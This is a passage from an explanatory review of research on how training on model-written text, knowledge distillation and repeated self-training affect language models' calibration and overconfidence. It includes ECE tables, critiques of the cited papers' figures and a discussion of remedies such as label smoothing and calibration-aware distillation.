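| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

LLaMA3-8B's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes, and Mistral-7B's was almost twice as high. For Gemma2-2B, the choice of dataset made almost no difference on MMLU. On two other tests, Alpaca again left LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B with the highest ECE of the three datasets. The datasets differ in size, topic and quality, so this isn't a matched comparison either. But it suggests that Alpaca is an unusually harmful example of model-written text, and that Zhu and colleagues might have found a smaller gap with a better synthetic dataset.

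A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds results for the base models. It tested models on two translated versions of MMLU, covering 29 and 42 languages. The next table shows ECE on the 42-language version, with results for a remedy called label smoothing in the last column.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes | OpenHermes with smoothing |
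|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Without smoothing, ECE rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and test. Both exceptions were for Mistral-7B on the 29-language version, where ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13. Confidence rose even in Yoruba, while accuracy in Yoruba stayed the same. The tuning data contains no Yoruba, so the models can't have learned this extra confidence from Yoruba text. Fine-tuning seems to have concentrated their probabilities in general.

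Label smoothing changes the target in the cross-entropy loss. Instead of assigning a probability of 1 to the token $x_t$ in the training text, the target sets aside a small share $\beta$ and spreads it over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$q(v) = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[v = x_t] + \frac{\beta}{|V|}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for "96" in the coat question is just over 0.90. Accuracy barely changed in most of these experiments. Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies, which already have more difficulty concentrating their probability. Smoothing also applies the same correction to easy and hard questions. ECE doesn't measure discrimination.

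Both papers connect the damage to diversity inside the network. They cite a mathematical bound on a model's calibration error on new kinds of text, which in simplified form is

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $E$ is the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and perfectly calibrated ones, and $d$ is the number of internal features. $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero if some features nearly duplicate others. Earlier research found that fine-tuning tends to make features more alike, which raises the limit. A higher limit allows larger errors but doesn't prove that they occur, and the limit applies equally to human-written and model-written text.

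No newer experiment appears to compare calibration after training on human answers versus model answers to the same prompts. Shimabucoro and colleagues list calibration error among their measures but don't include results for it in their tables.

### The mixing study

Another design varies the share of model-written text in the training data. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report roughly 300 training runs with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks. They fine-tuned a model on a task's existing training set and had it write new examples. They then trained it again on mixtures in which it had written 0 to 50% of the examples. In some conditions they repeated the cycle up to three times.

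Du and colleagues report calibration figures for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 30% synthetic data. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round, 0.21 after two and 0.28 after three. Accuracy fell from 24.1% to 23.8%, then 21.3% and 18.9%. They recommend ECE as an early warning of decline because it rose sharply in the first round while accuracy hardly changed.

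The paper is too inconsistent to support that recommendation. It gives an accuracy of 23.8% for this condition in its calibration analysis, but 19.3% for the same model, task, share and round in its other results. If 19.3% is correct, accuracy fell by a fifth in the first round and ECE gave no advance warning. The paper also reports about 180 runs for that part of the design, but five tasks, six mixtures and three repetitions make 90. It defines confidence as the highest probability given to any answer, but doesn't explain how this applies to written solutions, which have no fixed list of options.

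Even if the figures were reliable, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of authorship. A model that solves about a quarter of the test problems will probably write many wrong solutions, and Du and colleagues deliberately left the synthetic examples unfiltered. The training data therefore probably became less accurate as the synthetic share rose.

### Answers the student already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that familiar answers harmed calibration more than unfamiliar ones. A common worry about synthetic data is that a strong teacher writes answers its student can't know, so the student learns to assert things without knowing them. Earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues, as recounted by Wang and colleagues, supports part of this worry by showing that new knowledge introduced in fine-tuning can lead a model to make up facts.

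One study sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them in repeated attempts, then fine-tuned the model on six mixtures of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on similar questions and on two other tests.

Changes during training may explain this. With known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but giving the correct answers more probability still lowered the loss, so confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on unknown questions was also better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions.

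If this result extends to synthetic data, a teacher model that learned from much the same web pages as its student could make the student overconfident, because little of what the teacher writes would be new to the student. Text that human experts write about their specialities might do less harm. This is only an inference, since Wang and colleagues used existing benchmark questions and did not compare human and model authors.

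Removing the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead penalize high confidence, for example with label smoothing, but only on examples where the loss is already low. For Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### An assured style

Model-written answers often have an even, assured tone. A student that copied only the tone would show it mainly in its stated confidence.

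Instruction-tuned models state higher confidence than their pretrained versions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning raised a Llama model's mean stated confidence on easy science questions from 49.2% to 90.4%, while accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The model went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank.

Tone can't account for all of the changes in that study, because instruction tuning also concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer answers. For a Qwen model on MMLU, the entropy of the answers fell from 0.430 to 0.131. Instruction tuning changes many things besides tone, so comparing finished models can't show how much an assured style contributes.

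*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for estimating what kind of training data influenced a model's stated confidence. For each answer, the method retrieves ten training examples that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the confidence statement. It then uses gradients to estimate which group had more influence. If the examples that resemble the confidence statement did, the model was probably copying a manner of speaking. To compare the effects of human-written and model-written text, a researcher could apply the method to two models, one trained on human answers and one on model answers to the same prompts.

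### Narrow coverage

Zhu and colleagues' diversity explanation assumes that models write about a narrower range of things than people do. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose what to ask. Two Qwen3 models wrote thousands of questions and other tasks about each of three document collections, and the researchers traced each one to the passages that supported its answer.

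Together, the questions covered between 75.5% and 94.2% of the text, depending on the collection and model. Most of this coverage came from early questions, and later ones kept drawing on the same passages. With any one type of prompt, much of the text was either unused or used in many questions. Using several types helped only partly, because they led to many of the same passages. On the smallest collection, 55 to 68% of the passages covered by either of two prompt types were covered by both.

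Presentation also influenced which passages the questions covered. When Alimaskina and colleagues labelled an unremarkable paragraph as the most important passage in a banner above it, the share of questions touching that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

Model-written text can cover many facts but have little variety. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), model-written questions and answers contained the information needed to answer more test questions than the other synthetic texts did. But they were very similar to one another, and models learned less from them than from more varied study material.

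Neither study measured calibration or compared the models with human question writers, who may also favour headings and striking numbers. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest how narrow coverage could cause overconfidence. If one passage supplies many near-identical questions, the student soon learns the answer, and further practice raises its confidence without making it more accurate. A human-written dataset built from a few templates would have the same risk.

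### Feedback from people and models

Calibration can also get worse when people supply the training signal. An early example is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which He and colleagues cite as evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated and become overconfident after further training. GPT-4's further training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

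Leng and colleagues later proposed that language models learn to express high confidence when they are trained on scores from reward models, which often rate confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises this mechanism.

He et al. measured confidence at each training stage for two series of models. In the first, which began with LLaMA-7B and used Alpaca data, confidence rose throughout. In the second, Mistral-7B's confidence stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning, although ChatGPT had written the training conversations. The fine-tuned Mistral was the only model in the study to keep the calibration of its pretrained version, so model-written text doesn't always make a model overconfident.

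Mistral's confidence then rose sharply during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. GPT-4 had judged which answer in each pair was better. Preference training can therefore cause the same kind of harm even when a model replaces the human judges.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar general account by Xie and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence and training on rewards or preferences causes overconfidence. Mistral's history fits this account, but the LLaMA-7B series and most of the multilingual results do not, because supervised fine-tuning alone raised confidence or ECE in those cases.

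Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did no significant further damage to calibration, but their experiment is a weak test of human feedback. GPT-4 ranked the answers, LoRA limited the changes to the network, and the model had already been trained on Alpaca for three epochs.

If the pretrained version of a tuned model is available, it can help repair the damage to calibration. He et al. chose a temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its pretrained version, using only five examples per task. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, this was the only method they tested that improved calibration on every task.

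### A model's own answers

Training on a model's own phrasing may, in theory, disturb its calibration less than training on a person's. Text to which the model already assigns high probability has a low loss and usually causes smaller updates than unusual human wording, which shifts the model's probabilities in a new direction. No matched experiment seems to have tested whether the smaller updates protect calibration.

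The protection would also depend on leaving the model's answers unfiltered. If a developer keeps only the correct answers, or mixes in reference answers, the phrasing is still typical of the model, but the training targets no longer reflect its original uncertainty.

A model can also be too confident in its own answers without any training on them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models MMLU questions with a proposed answer, either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's reply, depending on how they measured it. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 7.6 to 22.2 points.

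The researchers supplied all four options in turn, including answers the model would not have chosen, so the effect came from where the answer appeared in the conversation, not from the model recognising its own style. Part of the effect may also come from the wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Either way, the experiment can't show how training on a model's own text affects its confidence.

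People who ask a model how sure it is may get better-calibrated confidence if they first put its answer into a new user message. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. It can't undo the effects of training, which were larger than those of the chat format when the researchers measured token confidence. The instruction-tuned versions of the six models had an average ECE 0.13 higher than the pretrained ones, and the chat format added another 0.03.

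## Does a student model inherit its teacher's confidence?

A student often picks up some of its teacher's overconfidence, but its calibration also depends on how accurate it becomes. When researchers used teachers that had seen the solutions, the students' confidence rose in every comparison. The students still became less overconfident on the tasks they trained on, because their accuracy rose more than their confidence.

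### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Training a student on its teacher's full probabilities is the most direct way to pass on the teacher's confidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) measured the effect on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter classifier that picks an option instead of writing text. The loss gave 70% of the weight to matching the teacher's probabilities and 30% to matching the correct answers.

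They also trained a probe, a small network that predicts the correct option from the teacher's hidden states. They then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's, which were less well calibrated.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
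| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 points |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

The two students had the same architecture and training questions, so the difference of about 15 points between their gaps comes from the probabilities they learned to match. Most of that difference reflects one student's lower confidence, since their accuracies are only 2.8 points apart. This is good evidence that a student can inherit overconfidence by learning to match its teacher's probabilities.

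The result is weaker evidence about how much confidence a student inherits. Random guessing would score 20% on this test, so both students had learned little algebra, and a small classifier may be overconfident on hard questions regardless of its teacher. A third student, trained only on the correct answers, reached 29.3% accuracy. Its confidence would show how much of the 21-point gap the teacher caused, but Brown and Russell leave this student out of their calibration analysis. They also report no measure of discrimination.

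Correcting the teacher's calibration before distillation may also make the student more accurate. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares 17 teachers and finds a strong correlation between a teacher's calibration error and its student's accuracy. Reducing the teacher's error with a standard calibration method improved distillation, as measured by the student's accuracy rather than its calibration.

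A developer who has only the teacher's text can't copy the teacher's probabilities directly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) found that training on one sampled answer per question made each student's outputs less varied, while students trained separately still differed a good deal from one another. Averaging $k$ teacher responses makes the sampling noise fall as $1/k$. For language models, the paper measured variation by how similar the answers were in meaning and did not check whether confidence matched accuracy. The result therefore shows sharpening, which would harm calibration only if the student's accuracy did not rise to match.

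### Why a calibrated teacher may not be enough

Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A smaller student learns to answer such questions with the same confidence but gets only 60 right. The student is overconfident by 20 percentage points because it copied the teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy.

A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly on every new question would also give the same answers, so it couldn't inherit the teacher's confidence without its accuracy. But real students are imperfect copies, and they may learn how confident to be more easily than which answer to be confident in. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) makes the general point that matching a teacher's distribution transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

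The problem could be worse in long tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, consider models that work in many steps, for example by calling tools. Let $\hat{R}(h_t)$ be a score that estimates, from the steps so far ($h_t$), how likely the task is to succeed. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated on the teacher's runs. The calibration-transfer gap is its largest error on the student's runs:

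$$\Delta(\pi_S) = \sup_{c}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_S}\bigl[Y \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = c\bigr] - c\,\bigr|$$

Here $\tau$ is a run by the student $\pi_S$, and $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the student completes 55% of the tasks with a score of 80%, the gap is at least 0.25.

One reason for such a gap is that a weaker student fails from positions where its teacher could have recovered. Another is that the student's early mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher rarely met and where nobody has checked the score. On-policy distillation could reduce the second problem, because the teacher supplies targets for text that the student wrote. Lin and colleagues found no study that tested this.

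Calibration can survive distillation in simpler settings. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teachers were designed to represent their uncertainty, and their students approached and sometimes exceeded them in accuracy and calibration on text classification. Perfect imitation would only match the teacher, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the training. Classification is also an easy case for transfer because the student makes one decision about a fixed text, and its earlier mistakes can't change its later inputs.

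A teacher may also be less sure than its student. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, distilled a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model into a 3-billion one. The teacher's guidance helped by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident and by only 0.5% where it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, the student was often less uncertain than the teacher before training. Ordinary distillation still pulls the student towards the teacher in these cases, and can overwrite a correct answer the student already favoured.

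Their remedy skips an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student unusually confident. This raised scores on writing, coding and mathematics tests, but it could also leave a student's confident errors uncorrected. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if the student's probabilities converge to the teacher's, the entropy of its predictions does too, which they call "conditional calibration". A student with the same entropy as its teacher is well calibrated only if the teacher was well calibrated and the student is about as accurate. Their experiments did not measure calibration error.

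### A teacher that has seen the solution

In one form of self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student. The student gets the question $x$, while the teacher gets $x$ and some privileged context $z$, such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that training this way makes students overconfident.

The student writes an answer $y$, and the loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each of its $T$ tokens:

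$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, z)\bigr)\right]$$

DeepSeek used the same divergence with its specialist teachers. In these experiments, every answer ended with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The loss covers that line too, so the student learns the teacher's stated confidence along with its reasoning.

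Zhang and colleagues support their argument with three mathematical propositions, which the coat question can illustrate. Suppose that without help a model answers 96 in 60% of its attempts and 100 in the other 40%. Half the time, the teacher's prompt contains a correct solution, which raises the success rate to 98%, and the other half it contains a misleading one, which lowers the rate to 22%. The average is still 60%.

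According to the first proposition, nobody can work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, because it depends on which solution the teacher saw. The best estimate, judged by squared error, is the average of 60%, which is also the student's own success rate. It misses by 38 points each time, a mean squared error of about 0.14. In general, with $\mu_T$ for the teacher's chance of success and $g$ for any estimate based only on the question,

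$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\bigr] > 0$$

The second proposition concerns entropy, which extra information lowers on average. Without a solution, the entropy over the answers 96 and 100 is 0.97 bits. It falls to 0.14 bits with the correct solution and 0.76 with the misleading one, an average of 0.45. The teacher's answers become more predictable, and the loss pushes the student towards the same narrow distribution even though the student doesn't have the extra information.

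The third proposition takes into account that developers give the teacher only correct solutions as context. With these, the teacher succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the student. A student that copies the teacher's certainty will therefore be overconfident in its own answers.

These results make it plausible that confidence will rise, but they don't show that the overconfidence gap will grow. The third proposition compares the teacher with the student's current success rate, which distillation is meant to raise. If that rate rises from 60% to 90%, a confidence of 98% is too high by 8 points instead of 38. The first proposition also depends on the misleading solutions. When the teacher sees only correct solutions, the best estimate of its success is 98%, not the student's 60%.

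The prompts may also cause overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues print an example for one training method in which the demonstration given to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher could copy that number whether or not the solution made it more certain of its answer. A run with the same demonstration but no confidence line would separate the two explanations. *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that privileged context changes how a teacher behaves as well as what information it has.

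### What the results support

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing methods, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) and self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In SDFT, the teacher receives a reference demonstration. In SDPO, it receives one of the student's attempts that a checker has marked correct. The tasks were multiple-choice chemistry questions and tool use, which requires choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. The table gives mean stated confidence and the overconfidence gap.

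| Model and task | Confidence before | SDFT | SDPO | Gap before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.935 | 0.587 | 0.481 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.324 | 0.320 | 0.311 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.949 | 0.493 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.367 | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The paper states that distillation "systematically worsens" overconfidence and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Its own figures contradict this, because the gap shrank in all eight comparisons even though confidence rose in each. Under SDPO, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in chemistry rose from 31.0% to 80.6%, while its confidence was already close to 0.9 and had little room to rise.

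ECE also fell in all four SDFT comparisons, from 0.587 to 0.486 for Qwen3-8B in chemistry but only from 0.324 to 0.321 in tool use. The SDPO figures warrant more caution because two reported ECEs are smaller than the corresponding overconfidence gaps (0.298 against 0.311, and 0.286 against 0.319), which is impossible if both measures come from the same answers. Either figure would still be lower than before training.

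The claim about discrimination is better supported. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, this score gives no credit for ties. SDFT raised the score in two comparisons and lowered it in two, from 0.488 to 0.397 for Olmo in chemistry and from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B in tool use.

Much of the larger drop may come from ties, since nearly all of that model's answers had a confidence close to 1. If every pair that did not count in its favour were a tie, its AUROC would be 0.54, about the same as guessing. Its AUROC before training could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, so it is unclear how much AUROC fell. Either way, the trained model's confidence would give almost no help to a person deciding which answers to check.

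Overconfidence did grow when the students were tested on a task they had not trained on. After SDFT on one task, ECE on the other rose in all four cases. For Olmo, training on tool use raised ECE in chemistry from 0.492 to 0.574, as confidence rose to 0.903 and accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%. The other three increases were 0.014 or less, which could easily be chance. The tool-use test appears to be very small, since the accuracies reported for it in the SDFT experiments all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 68.

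It is less clear that SDPO's informed teacher caused the poor calibration. The comparison also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has no teacher that has seen the solution. It samples several attempts at a question and rewards the correct ones. GRPO left the models about as badly calibrated as SDPO did, with an ECE of 0.169 to 0.353 across the four combinations of model and task, compared with 0.157 to 0.314 for SDPO.

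Zhang and colleagues also propose a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", under which more capable models remain just as overconfident. They base it partly on tests of 12 commercial and open models on the chemistry questions. But the six least accurate models had the six highest calibration errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, and the lowest ECE, 0.027. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Several other models gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 71.9% of the time. Their developers trained them in many different ways, though, so the test can't show whether distillation caused their confidence.

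The evidence therefore supports narrower claims than the paper's main one. Distillation from an informed teacher raised the student's stated confidence, sometimes so much that it no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The extra confidence carried over to tasks where accuracy had not improved as much. Distillation did not worsen average calibration on the tasks used for training.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

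The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning but takes the confidence target from the student's own results. For each training question, the student makes $K$ attempts without seeing the solution, and a checker marks them. The target is the share that are right:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

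where $R(x, a_k)$ is 1 if attempt $a_k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If the student gets the coat question right in five of eight attempts, the target is 0.625. The method writes this number into the confidence line of the student's answer and also into the teacher's prompt, in place of a figure such as 1.0. The teacher still has the solution but now favours 0.625 when it reaches the confidence line. The target rises during training if the student gets better at the question.

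Eight attempts per question were enough in the tests. With a single attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1, and the model stayed overconfident. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the method needs no extra ones there, but SDFT needs $K$ more. After training, the model states its confidence in one pass, so users don't have to sample it repeatedly.

The table shows ECE for SDFT with and without the remedy. "Same task" means the model trained on the kind of task it was tested on, and "other task" means it trained only on the other kind.

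| Model and test | Before training | SDFT, same task | CaOPD, same task | SDFT, other task | CaOPD, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.587 | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.599 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.329 | 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.381 | 0.320 |

On the trained tasks, CaOPD reduced ECE substantially, and accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than with ordinary SDFT. The ranking score for Qwen3-8B in tool use recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. The handling of ties can't fully explain this improvement, because the CaOPD student's AUROC was at least 0.555, which is higher than the ordinary student's could have been.

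The remaining errors are large. For Qwen3-8B in tool use, the overconfidence gap was almost zero, at −0.007, but ECE was 0.228, so the model was still overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. The target also limits what the model can learn about individual answers. If the student gets a question right in five of eight attempts, the target is 0.625 for all eight, including the three wrong ones. The model can therefore learn which questions it tends to get wrong, but not which attempts at a question failed.

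Combined with SDPO, CaOPD lowered the reported ECE in all four comparisons, though only from 0.157 to 0.141 for Qwen3-8B in chemistry. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that penalises badly calibrated confidence, achieved a similar ECE of 0.143 on that test, so CaOPD's main advantage over it there was accuracy (80.3% against 65.8%).

Zhang and colleagues describe the skill the model acquires as general, but the results on new tasks only partly support this. ECE was lower than with ordinary SDFT in all four cases, and lower than before training. After training on chemistry, though, Qwen3-8B still had a mean confidence of 0.954 in its tool-use answers, with an accuracy of 64.7%. In two of the four cases, the ranking score was lower than the untrained model's.

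Training on one task after another gave similarly mixed results. Qwen3-8B, trained on tool use and then chemistry, had an ECE of 0.126 in chemistry with CaOPD and 0.513 with ordinary SDFT. Olmo, trained in the opposite order, became underconfident in tool use with CaOPD. Its mean confidence was 0.427, although 67.6% of its answers were right. Its ECE of 0.285 was barely better than the 0.294 of ordinary SDFT, so CaOPD can evidently replace overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence.

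The method also needs a way to tell which attempts are right. When no checker exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how often the student's attempts agree with an answer from the informed teacher. For Qwen3-8B, this worked almost as well as using a checker, with an ECE of 0.271 compared with 0.266 in chemistry, and 0.240 compared with 0.228 in tool use. It would work less well if the teacher's answers were often wrong.

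### Lost expressions of doubt

An informed teacher can also change how a student reasons before it states any confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt or a change of mind, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, with different amounts of help.

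| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Mean length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution, without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Doubt words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to fewer than 5 with the full solution, so shorter answers only partly explain why there were fewer of them.

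Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers changed its scores little. Training on the aided ones lowered its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on the easier MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Filtering for correctness would not have prevented these drops, because every training answer was already correct.

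The lost doubt words may not be the only cause. The aided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the student also saw much less text and learned to stop sooner. To test the effect of these words more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on each of the ten words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. Discouraging these words can therefore harm performance, but the penalty may have removed useful steps along with the expressions of doubt, because a word like "check" often introduces an actual check.

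A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), describes a similar test in which four models trained on 800 of their own solutions written without expressions of uncertainty. All four scored lower on AIME24 afterwards. The largest drop was from 50% to 30%, but the test has only 30 problems, and two of the other drops were only two problems each.

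In chemistry, by contrast, self-distillation produced shorter answers and higher scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions are of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. There are about 14,000 distinct mathematics problems, and the tests include kinds of problem the model hasn't practised. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, shortening the answers further began to lower even the training scores relative to GRPO.

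This may explain why the overconfidence gap shrank in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, whose chemistry questions come from the same collection. Accuracy rose there, which offset the rise in confidence. If self-distillation raised confidence in mathematics in the same way while accuracy fell, the gap would widen. Neither group measured this, because Kim and colleagues counted words instead of recording confidence, and Zhang and colleagues did not test mathematics.

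The effect can also build up during training. In some versions of self-distillation, the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, so when the student learns to express less doubt, the teacher soon does too. Kim and colleagues found that even moving the teacher only 5% of the way towards the student at each step shortened answers more and lowered scores further than using a fixed teacher. They recommend keeping the teacher fixed at the starting model. Zhang and colleagues used the same 5% rate, so part of the rise in confidence they measured may come from the moving teacher.

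## What happens to confidence when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers?

In the most detailed experiment on this question, Sumit and colleagues put a small model through five rounds of self-training, without a better-informed teacher or any feedback on which answers were right. Its accuracy barely changed, but it became more confident, and its most confident answers contained more mistakes. Most of the narrowing in its output came from two ordinary choices in the training loop, so repeated self-training doesn't have to narrow a model's output.

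### Model collapse

The best-known research on such loops concerns a different problem, called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe what happens when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Early on, the models lose rare kinds of text. Later, their output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data.

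Researchers have named three causes of collapse: finite samples, networks that can't represent the data exactly, and training procedures that don't find the best fit. Finite samples alone are enough. Suppose a model answers the coat question with "96" 80% of the time and "100" 20% of the time, and the next model exactly copies the frequencies in ten sampled answers. There is an 11% chance that "100" never appears among the ten, and then no later model can recover it. If the process continues long enough, only one answer survives, with an 80% chance that it is "96" and a 20% chance that it is "100".

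Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous generation's continuations of that text. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on real text rose over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each training set.

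In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models on model-written text. When each generation's text replaced the previous data, the loss on test data kept rising. When they added the new text to all the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell. Earlier research had shown that, for simple linear models, the error grows without limit when the data are replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it stays below a fixed bound when the data accumulate. The "real" data in their language experiments were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments show the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote them.

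The damage can be small over a few rounds, even when a model trains only on its own text. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on a billion tokens of their own text per round. After three rounds with text generated without prompts, the average test score had fallen from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger one. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised its score to 60.6, so the settings alone don't explain the decline.

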